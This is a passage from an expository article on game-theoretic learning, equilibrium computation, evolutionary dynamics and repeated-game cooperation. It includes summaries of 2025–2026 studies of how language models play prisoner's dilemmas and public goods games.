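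The record of all the rounds can be treated as a lottery over combinations of actions. If every agent's average regret is at most ε, none of them could gain more than ε by committing to one fixed action while the others kept playing according to the lottery. When ε is zero, the lottery is a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a weaker condition than correlated equilibrium, which requires that a player have no reason to deviate even after learning the action the lottery has assigned to it.

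A version of rock-paper-scissors shows that having no regret is a weak condition. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and a tie scores 1/2 for each agent. Two agents both play rock, then both play paper, then both play scissors, and repeat, so each gets 1/2 a round. An agent that always played the same action against this sequence would win, tie and lose equally often, for an average of 1/6, so neither agent has any regret. But an agent that knows the pattern could score 1 by playing paper when it is due to play rock. The equal mix of the three ties is therefore not a correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium either, because the agents' choices are not independent.

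Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, at least for the players' average strategies, which form an approximate equilibrium when both players have low average regret. Suppose each player's average regret is at most ε, and let v be the row player's average payoff. Then no row action earns more than v + ε against the column player's average strategy, and no column action reduces the payoff of the row player's average strategy below v − ε. Either player could therefore gain at most 2ε by departing from its average strategy while the other player keeps to its own.

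*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) recounts that agents' average strategies can converge while the strategies they play each round cycle or behave chaotically, even in zero-sum games. Convergence of the average may be enough for someone who cares about total profit over a year, but it is little comfort if a single bad round can do serious harm.

### Limits on learning rules

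Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) showed in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled learning rule always finds a Nash equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment can depend on everyone's current strategies and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others. Agents that work for different owners and keep their goals private are normally limited to such rules.

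The theorem covers deterministic rules under which strategies change smoothly in continuous time, with each change depending on the current strategies but not on earlier ones. Every game in the family Hart and Mas-Colell consider has exactly one equilibrium. A rule converges in a game if it reaches that equilibrium from every starting point and small displacements from it die out exponentially. If the family includes one of the particular games they describe, along with all games with nearly the same payoffs, no uncoupled rule converges in every game of the family.

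One example has three players, each with two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the symmetric version, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose each action with probability one half. A small change to player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium to a point where player 1 uses its first action with some other probability y, while players 2 and 3 still mix evenly. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must move player 1 in the same way in both. Player 1 stands still at the new equilibrium, so it must also stand still at that point in the original game, which means that it never corrects its own small errors.

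The same argument applies to players 2 and 3, so every diagonal entry is zero in the matrix that describes how small displacements evolve. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so here they sum to zero. They therefore cannot all have negative real parts, as they must for the equilibrium to be stable in the required sense.

In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a pure equilibrium with probability one, if the game has one. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that when there are many players relative to the number of actions each has, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small share of the games that have one. These searches may take a long time, and they can't succeed in games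 without a pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies.

In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) dropped the restriction on information, so a rule for updating strategies may use every player's payoffs. They considered deterministic, continuous rules, in continuous or discrete time, that never move players away from a Nash equilibrium. They count a rule as convergent if some continuous function of the strategies keeps falling whenever play is not at an equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They proved that at least one game with two players and three actions each has no convergent rule of this kind.

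The equilibria of that game form a closed loop. A convergent rule would carry the whole space of mixed strategies into a thin tube around the loop. No such rule can exist, because the tube has a hole through it, the space of strategies has none, and a continuous motion of this kind cannot create one.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. The game is degenerate, meaning that its loop of equilibria depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs, and almost any small change to the payoffs would break it. For every nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that does converge, by picking an equilibrium and moving straight toward it, but the players would first have to know where that equilibrium is. The theorem also does not cover random rules. A second result is less fragile. For a non-negligible set of games, no rule converges even to the ε-approximate equilibria, for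 some fixed ε. This result needs the stronger assumption that players stay put at every approximate equilibrium. In the 2022 preprint, the technique works for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) conclude in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the main obstacle to learning an equilibrium is probably computational. They conjecture that if a learning rule converged in every game and players could compute each step quickly, then all problems in the class PPAD would have fast algorithms, which most complexity theorists doubt. They proved versions of this for two families of rules, but the general conjecture is open.

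### The difficulty of computing an equilibrium

PPAD is the class of problems that can be recast as a particular search through an enormous network of one-way arrows. Each point in the network has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a short program can list any point's neighbours. Given one point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. Such a point must exist because the path has to stop somewhere, but following the path may take an exponential number of steps. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for the whole class.

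Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for three-player games. Their result concerns approximate equilibria with a very small error, because some three-player games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities. NP-completeness does not suit the problem because much of the difficulty of NP-complete problems comes from the possibility that no solution exists, and a Nash equilibrium always exists. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that the problem is also PPAD-complete for two players, even when the permitted error shrinks only as a fixed power of the number of actions, such as one over that number.

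If the permitted error stays fixed as the game grows, an older algorithm takes about n^(log n) steps for a game with n actions, which is slow but far from exponential. This is probably close to the best possible. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) restates Rubinstein's theorem that, if the path-following problem above takes nearly exponential time, there is a fixed error for which no algorithm is much faster.

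Daskalakis and colleagues question equilibrium as a prediction of behavior: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." The same applies to a population of AI agents, because they run on computers. If their learning reached an equilibrium quickly in every game, simulating them would be a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. Agents could still converge slowly, or converge quickly in the games that come up in practice, without contradicting these results. PPAD-completeness concerns the hardest games of a given size, and some games are much easier, such as the purchasing game, which an analyst can solve by hand.

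Equilibria are easier to compute in two-player zero-sum games. Linear programming finds one in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. This result does not extend to games between two teams whose members choose separately. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that finding an equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete with only two players on each team, even when a small error is allowed.

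Correlated equilibria are also computable in polynomial time if the game is given as a payoff table, and Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules can converge to them. However, *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Sandholm, 2026) shows that approximating one is PPAD-complete in polytope games, where each player chooses a point in a many-dimensional solid with flat sides instead of an option from a list.

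### Games in which improvement must end

Potential games are the most useful class in which agents do arrive. A game is a potential game if there is one function Φ of everyone's actions such that, whenever a single player i changes its action from aᵢ to bᵢ,

uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Every time a player improves its own payoff, Φ rises by the same amount, so the players can never return to an earlier combination of actions. A finite game has finitely many combinations, so the improvements must eventually stop. They can stop only when no player gains by switching alone, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. This holds wherever the players start and in whatever order they move.

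The network game from the first section, in which players split the cost of shared links, is a potential game. Let each link with cost c and k users contribute c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) to a total. A player who joins the link pays c/(k + 1), and the total rises by the same amount. A player who switches to save money therefore always lowers the total. Some procedures for reaching agreement have the same structure.

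Agents can reach an equilibrium and still get a bad outcome. The prisoner's dilemma is also a potential game. With the payoffs used earlier, Φ can be 0 when both agents cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both defect, so each time an agent switches to raise its own payoff, the pair moves towards mutual defection.

The argument also requires the players to move one at a time. Suppose two agents are sharing one network link while an identical link is empty. If both switch at once, they end up sharing the other link, and this can repeat indefinitely. The nine Haiku agents in the previous section that all chose the recovered server risked the same problem. Staggering the moves, or letting each agent switch only with some probability, would usually prevent it. Even when agents move one at a time, reaching an equilibrium can take a very large number of steps, because the proof shows only that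 no combination of choices repeats.

In two-player zero-sum games, some algorithms improve on no-regret learning by making the strategies themselves converge, not just their averages. Milionis and colleagues mention optimistic mirror descent and the extra-gradient method. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest that their theorem does not apply to zero-sum or potential games because in those games you can infer something about the other player's payoffs from your own.

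### Patient learners

*Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, November 2026) gives a more general reason to expect equilibrium, although its theorem starts from a population that has already settled down. The paper models a large population for each role in a game. In every period, agents play random opponents and see only what happened in their own match. Each agent survives to the next period with probability γ, and new agents replace those that leave. Agents discount later payoffs by a factor of δ per period. Each agent believes that its opponents' strategies are fixed, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses the best long-run plan for experimenting and playing.

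In a steady state, the mix of experiences in each population stays constant even though individuals come and go. Fudenberg and He proved that as both δ and γ approach 1, any limit of the steady-state strategies is a Nash equilibrium. This holds because patient agents find experimenting worthwhile, so their average loss from choosing worse actions shrinks to zero. Fudenberg and David Levine proved a similar result in 1993, but it required lifetimes to grow faster than patience, while the new theorem allows any relative rates.

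Their commuting example shows why patience matters. Travellers choose between route B, which always has a delay of 1/2, and route A, whose delay is 1 with a probability equal to the share of travellers on it and 0 otherwise. New travellers expect A's delay to average 3/4, and only those who take A learn about it. If δγ is below 1/3, nobody ever tries A, although it would be free of delay. As δγ approaches 1, half the travellers end up on A, which is the equilibrium. An AI agent that loses its memory after every task is like a traveller who makes only one trip, so it has no reason to experiment unless it passes on what it learns.

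The theorem also restricts agents' initial beliefs. Roughly, agents must not dismiss any behaviour too strongly, or assume too close a link between an opponent's behaviour in different situations. Fudenberg and He construct a three-player game in which agents' beliefs rule nothing out but assume too close a link. However patient the agents are, the population can stay at an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium. More importantly, the theorem describes steady states and does not show that a population reaches one, so it is compatible with the impossibility results.

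### Returning after a disturbance

Evolutionary game theory began as a way to study animals that inherit their behaviour, but it also applies to software. If users copy the agent configurations that do well and drop those that do badly, the population of agents can change even though no agent learns.

A strategy x is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist any small group of newcomers with a different strategy y. In symbols, u(x, y) is the payoff to x against y. For every y other than x, one of two conditions must hold:

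- u(x, x) > u(y, x), so newcomers do worse against the established strategy, or
- u(x, x) = u(y, x) and u(x, y) > u(y, y), so newcomers do equally well against it but worse when they meet one another.

Every evolutionarily stable strategy forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, but not every equilibrium passes this test.

The replicator dynamics describe how the population changes over time. If xₐ is the share of agents that use action a, then

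dxₐ/dt = xₐ × (payoff of a − average payoff in the population).

Actions that do better than average spread, and the rest decline.

The hawk-dove game shows how an agent's payoff can depend on which opponent it meets. Two agents compete for a prize worth 2. Two doves share it, while a hawk that meets a dove takes all of it. Two hawks fight, and each is equally likely to win the prize or lose 4, so each expects a payoff of (2 − 4)/2 = −1.

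| Hawk-dove | Hawk | Dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hawk** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **Dove** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk expects −h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 3h and a dove expects 1 − h. These are equal at h = 1/2. The replicator equation becomes

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h),

which is positive when fewer than half the agents are hawks and negative when more than half are. An update that turned some doves into hawks would therefore correct itself, because the extra hawks would mostly hurt one another. The half-and-half mix is evolutionarily stable.

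Now suppose the agents belong to two populations, such as buyers' agents and sellers' agents, and each agent meets only agents from the other population. With hawk shares h and k, the equations are

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2k) and dk/dt = k(1 − k)(1 − 2h).

Half hawks in each population is still a Nash equilibrium. But suppose a disturbance leaves 51% hawks among the buyers' agents and 49% among the sellers'. The buyers' agents now meet fewer hawks, so they get a higher payoff from being hawks, while the sellers' agents meet more hawks and get a higher payoff from being doves. The gap between the shares grows, at first in proportion to e^(t/2), until the buyers' agents are all hawks and the sellers' agents are all doves. Only the matching has changed, not the payoff table, so we can't tell from the table alone whether the mix is stable.

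When two populations play matching pennies under the replicator dynamics, their strategy shares circle the equilibrium without converging to it, and a disturbance moves them to a different orbit. For such cases, *α-Rank*, a method for evaluating agents, replaces Nash equilibrium with the set of behaviours the evolutionary dynamics lead to, including cycles.

### Repeated errors and the stag hunt

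Evolutionary stability concerns one small disturbance, but real agents keep making mistakes, and occasionally many mistakes happen at once. In a two-player game with two actions, like the stag hunt, there can be two equilibria in which both players take the same action. Such an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. In the stag hunt from the first section, where half a stag is worth 2 and a hare 1, the two actions do equally well against that opponent, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. If a hare is worth 1.5, hunting stag is the better choice only when the other hunter does so with a probability above 3/4. The hare equilibrium is then risk-dominant, although both hunters would still prefer to share a stag.

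Suppose 20 agents play this version. In each round, every agent picks the action that would have done best on average against the other 19 in the previous round, but makes an error with probability 1%. Stag is the better choice only if at least 15 of the others hunted stag. If everyone is hunting stag, the group recovers from four simultaneous errors, but five lead it to switch to hare. Once everyone is hunting hare, returning to stag takes 16 simultaneous errors.

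With a 1% error rate, five or more errors occur in the same round about once in 730,000 rounds, and sixteen practically never do. The group may hunt stag for a very long time, but in the long run it will hunt hare almost all the time. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed the idea of stochastic stability in 1990. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the error rate shrinks to zero. In this game, hunting hare is the only stochastically stable equilibrium.

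How long the agents take to shift to hare matters as much as where they end up. If the error rate is 5% instead of 1%, they shift after about 400 rounds on average. Over a few thousand rounds, the starting point therefore determines almost all of the group's behavior at a 1% error rate, but very little of it at 5%.

### Selection among strategies written by language models

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar tested how strategies written by language models fare under selection, extending an earlier study by Willis and colleagues. The models were GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma under each of three prompts. The default prompt described the game directly, the second disguised it as a situation such as a trade negotiation, and the third had the model criticise and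 rewrite its default strategies. The models converted the strategies into Python programs, which played 1,000-round matches with the payoffs from the table in the first section.

These programs supplied the agents' behaviour in a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a small population. Each of the 12 agents had an attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral) and drew a strategy of that kind at random for every match. At each step, a copy of one agent replaces another, and agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. Eventually all the agents have the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar ran the process 500 times for each combination of model, prompt, starting mix and noise level. With noise, each intended move had a 10% chance of being flipped.

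| Starting mix (aggressive : cooperative : neutral) | Noise | Aggressive takeovers if payoffs made no difference | Average over 12 model-prompt combinations | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 : 4 : 4 | None | 33% | 13% | 2–27% |
| 4 : 4 : 4 | 10% | 33% | 29% | 14–40% |
| 8 : 2 : 2 | None | 67% | 42% | 12–65% |
| 8 : 2 : 2 | 10% | 67% | 65% | 52–77% |

Without noise, selection worked against aggression in every combination, even when aggressive agents began as the majority. Noise removed most of this effect. When aggressive agents began as the majority in noisy conditions, they took over about as often as they would have by chance, and somewhat more often in three combinations. One likely reason is that many cooperative strategies retaliate, so a single flipped move can set off a series of defections.

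The head-to-head payoffs help explain why the starting mix matters more in some cases than in others. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the default prompt, aggressive agents averaged 1.00 a round against each other, while cooperative agents averaged 1.89 against aggressive ones. Cooperative agents could therefore invade an aggressive population, and aggressive takeovers rose only from 2% to 12% when the starting majority was aggressive. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the disguised prompt, each attitude did better than the other in a population of its own kind, as in the stag hunt. These payoffs imply that in a large population with only these two attitudes, cooperation beats aggression only while fewer than about 72% of agents are aggressive. The aggressive-majority start is close to that threshold, and aggressive takeovers rose from 24% to 65% under it.

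Zúñiga Bolívar calls these end states equilibria, but they are not necessarily Nash equilibria. The process has no mutation, so whichever attitude takes over stays for good, even if a newcomer could do better. The study therefore shows which end states populations reach, but gives little evidence on whether they would return to them after a disturbance. It also used a single set of strategies for each model and prompt, and each provider's own model wrote the code, so a difference between providers may partly reflect programming. The strategies themselves never changed, so populations adapted only through selection.

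### Agents that do not adapt

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested whether LLM agents adapt during a game. The June 2026 study used open models from the Qwen 2.5 family with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are small and old compared with today's leading models. Teo interpreted their play through level-k reasoning, in which a level-0 player does not think strategically and a player at each higher level best responds to the level below.

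In one game, players guess a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players guess 50 on average, level-1 players, who respond to them, guess about 33, and level-2 players, who respond to level 1, guess about 22. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. People's first guesses average about 37 but are spread over several levels. Each Qwen model's guesses were concentrated on one or two numbers. Larger models mostly guessed lower, although the 32-billion-parameter model's guesses rose back to about 44.

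The other game was a ten-round public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so contributing a token costs the contributor 0.6 but benefits the group. In the human data that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose on average at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. The largest model gave more when the game had no fixed end, but it almost never cut its contribution when told that a round was the last.

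Teo concludes that the models recall a level of reasoning that fits the type of game and then stick to it. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive. When Teo asked the 32-billion-parameter model how much it would contribute if the others contributed a given average, its answers rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, close to the human range. An agent that responds this way may have little reason to change in a group of near-copies, because the others keep contributing about as much as it expects. Newer models may behave differently. Teo cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which models did defect in the last round.

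If agents don't adapt, learning cannot take them to an equilibrium, and the theorems about no-regret and patient learners do not apply to them. Their steady behaviour is also poor evidence of equilibrium. An agent that contributes 10 tokens in every round of Teo's game could gain 6 a round by contributing nothing, and this deviation gain stays the same however long the pattern lasts. Measuring the deviation gain directly is better than waiting for play to settle and assuming the gain is zero.

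Adaptation may still happen outside the game, when owners replace agents that do badly or developers retrain them. The replicator and Moran models then fit better than models of individual learning, but this adaptation may take months. In the meantime, a single agent that adapts can exploit the others. If four agents each contribute 10 tokens, they all end the round with 26. If one stops contributing, it gets 32 and the others get 22 each. If the other three are fixed, this will continue until somebody replaces them.

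## Cooperation in repeated social dilemmas

The free-rider at the end of the previous section does well because the other three agents never respond to it. When players meet repeatedly and react to earlier moves, a player who defects can lose more in later rounds than it gains now. Cooperation can then be a Nash equilibrium even among players who care only about their own payoffs.

### Punishment that makes cooperation pay

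Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the game has no fixed end. Both play a strategy called grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. As in the Markov games earlier, each round's payoff counts γ times as much as the payoff in the round before.

A player who always cooperates gets 3 every round, worth 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 5 once and at most 1 in every later round, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

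3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, or γ ≥ 1/2. The comparison is the same in any later round, so two players using grim trigger are in equilibrium whenever this condition holds. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if it remains an equilibrium after every history, including those in which a player has deviated.

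γ can also be the probability that there will be another round. At γ = 1/2, the game lasts two rounds on average, so cooperation does not require a long relationship. It does require that the players never know which round is the last, and many experimenters therefore hide the end. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), for example, games last thirty rounds, but the prompt only mentions a good chance of another round.

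Grim trigger works badly when players make mistakes. If each player picks the wrong action 1% of the time, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, and it ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, is more forgiving. Because its punishment is milder, it needs more patient players. Someone who defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 twice, so defecting is profitable unless γ is at least 2/3.

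### The folk theorem

Grim trigger illustrates a much more general result, the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs they could produce together can arise in some equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. With three or more players, the theorem needs a further technical condition. *CoopEval* uses a related result: if every player prefers some combination of actions to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, repetition can sustain that combination in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

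The theorem's drawback is that it permits so many equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium, however patient the players are. One player can also always cooperate while the other defects every second round, and this is an equilibrium if γ is at least 0.85 and any departure leads to permanent defection. The exploited player averages 1.5 a round and the other averages 4, but the exploited player would get only 1 a round under permanent defection. Repetition lowers the price of stability from 3 to 1, since full cooperation is now an equilibrium, but the price of anarchy is still 3. Rival sellers can sustain high prices in the same way, at their customers' expense.

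### Games with a known end

If both players know that the game has ten rounds, they seem to have no reason to cooperate. No rounds follow round ten, so both defect in it. Nothing that happens in round nine can then affect round ten, so both defect in round nine as well, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning, called backward induction, leaves each player with 10 points instead of the 30 they would get by cooperating throughout.

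The small gain from deviating suggests that the conclusion is fragile. Two grim-trigger players get 30 each in a ten-round game, and the best deviation is to defect only in the last round, which yields 32. The gain is 2 however long the game is, so in a hundred-round game it is less than 1% of the total. Cooperation unravels only because each player expects the other to take the gain, expects the other to expect this, and so on.

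Reputation can also support cooperation when the number of rounds is fixed. Suppose a player thinks that the partner uses grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. In a game of T rounds, always defecting yields an expected payoff of T + 4q. Cooperating until the partner defects, but defecting in the last round, yields T − 1 + q(2T + 3). The cooperative plan is better when q is above 1/(2T − 1), which is 1/19, or about 5%, for ten rounds.

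A selfish partner then has a reason to imitate grim trigger, because a good reputation yields a payoff of 3 a round instead of 1. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson developed this argument in 1982 and showed that a small doubt about the other player's type can support cooperation until near the end of a long game.

### Cooperation by 25 language models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (April 2026) measured how 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games, over 51,906 trials and about 827,000 decisions. The main prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs used above. Most games last ten rounds, and the prompt states the number of rounds. Neutral letters stand for the actions, so a word such as "defect" cannot sway the choice.

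The models behaved fairly similarly in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates pool ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

Cooperation rates moved in opposite directions across successive OpenAI and Google models. OpenAI's fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash series, they rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. Neither trend continued in the larger models that followed. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7%, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

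The overall rates also depend on the opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, mostly frontier models, played only fixed strategies, in one trial per pairing. Comparing how the models responded to the same move is therefore safer. After an opponent cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 68.5% and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%, so uncooperative opponents cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's low overall rate.

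Haiku's opponents may explain part of its lower cooperation rate. They cooperated about 50% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.6's opponents. Based on its response rates, Haiku would have cooperated about 51% of the time instead of 40% if its opponents had cooperated as often as Opus 4.6's did. By this estimate, the opponents could account for about a third of the 32-point gap between the two models, although each model's own defections also provoked some of its opponents' defections.

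### The last round

Affonso found that in the last round, the newest Claude models cooperated about as often as in the round before, while the Gemini 3 models stopped cooperating altogether. GPT-5 Nano had hardly cooperated even before then. Some models fell between these patterns.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
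| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that they may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction.

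Defecting in the last round requires no backward induction, however, because that round is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which defection is better whatever the opponent does. Backward induction is needed only to justify defecting earlier, which Gemini 3 Pro did not do. Defecting earlier would not have helped against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, because the best response to both is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. A model that cooperates in round ten is either ignoring the round number or accepting a lower payoff.

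Opus 4.6's last-round cooperation has a simpler explanation than concern for the opponent, which is that the model follows a rule similar to tit-for-tat and does not change it at the end. Concern for the opponent does not fit the model's behavior very well. Suppose a player adds the opponent's payoff, weighted by θ, to its own. If it expects the opponent to cooperate in the last round, it should cooperate when 3 + 3θ is at least 5, so θ must be at least 2/3. If it expects the opponent to defect, it should cooperate when 5θ is at least 1 + θ, so a θ of 1/4 is enough. A player that cares enough to cooperate with cooperators should therefore cooperate with defectors too. Opus 4.6 cooperated after only 4.5% of its opponents' defections, although this figure pools all rounds, and retaliation can be strategic early in a game.

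The largest model in Teo's experiments was much weaker, but it also seldom cut its contribution in the last round. It did, however, give 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more per round when the game had no fixed end.

The six recent models in *CoopEval* consistently defected in four one-shot social dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. But their prompts gave them selfish goals, which may explain much of the difference from Affonso's results. Comparing one model's choices in a single-round game and in the last round of ten, with the same prompt, would be more informative.

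### Larger groups and reasoning models

Punishment works best when the same two players keep meeting. *CoopEval* found that cooperation based on repetition deteriorated sharply when the other players varied. A player that will not meet its partner again has no reason to fear retaliation unless future partners can see its record. The record may also need to show what its past partners had done, since otherwise future partners cannot tell whether the player was cheating or punishing a cheat.

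In larger groups, punishment is hard to aim. The public goods game from the previous section is an example. In its general form, N players have e tokens each, and the pot grows by a factor α, between 1 and N, before they share it equally. A player who contributes cᵢ gets

e − cᵢ + α(c₁ + … + c_N)/N.

In Teo's version, with four players, 20 tokens and α = 1.6, a player gets 32 if everyone contributes everything, 44 as the only free-rider and 20 if nobody contributes. Grim trigger again sustains full cooperation when γ is at least one half. But the punishment harms the other cooperators as much as the culprit, and mistakes are more frequent in a larger group. If each player makes a mistake 1% of the time, the first mistake occurs after about 25 rounds on average in a group of four and after about seven in a group of sixteen.

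In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents punish specific other agents. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds with 20 tokens each and α = 1.6. In every round, each agent first chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Taking 3 tokens from another agent cost the punisher 1 token. Punishment is a social dilemma too, because everyone would prefer somebody else to pay for it.

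| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are worse at sustaining cooperation. o1-mini's explanations often referred to the Nash equilibrium or to maximising its own payoff. The evidence is thin because the results for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning come from one run each, and the models also differ in ways other than their use of reasoning. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

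Affonso's data allow a closer comparison but do not show the same effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than its standard model, V3. Reasoning probably helps a model find the best response, but whether the model plays that response seems to depend more on its training and the goal it has been given.

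### Contributions that ignore the stakes

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a game in which cooperation is sometimes pointless. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses it all with probability p.

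Suppose the pool ends at exactly 120. A player who has paid x keeps 40 − x. If that player had paid nothing, the pool would have missed its target and the player would have kept 40(1 − p) on average. No player therefore gains by switching to zero if each x is at most 40p. The average payment has to be 20, so an equilibrium that reaches the target exists only when p is at least 1/2. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody pays whenever p is below 1, because no player can fund the target alone. When p is above 1/2, the game therefore resembles the stag hunt, with a good equilibrium and a bad one. When p is below 1/2, the group does best if nobody pays.

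Groups of six copies of each model played at eleven levels of risk, from 0 to 1. The best possible average payoff was 25.5.

| Model | Average payment at zero risk | Groups that reached the target | Average expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
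| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Four of the five models paid even when there was no risk. Paying in this case is a stronger test than last-round cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the money helps nobody, so neither kindness nor caution can justify it. Apart from Grok, the models paid almost the same at every positive level of risk. Three of them could usually identify the plan with the higher expected payoff when asked separately, but this hardly affected their payments.

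Stating the player's goal had a larger effect. Adding to a neutrally worded prompt that only the player's own cash mattered cut Haiku's payment at zero risk from 18.0 to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. With that addition, only Luna responded strongly to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 on average when p was 0.1 and 20.1 when it was 0.9. So the models cooperate by default partly because the prompt leaves the goal open.

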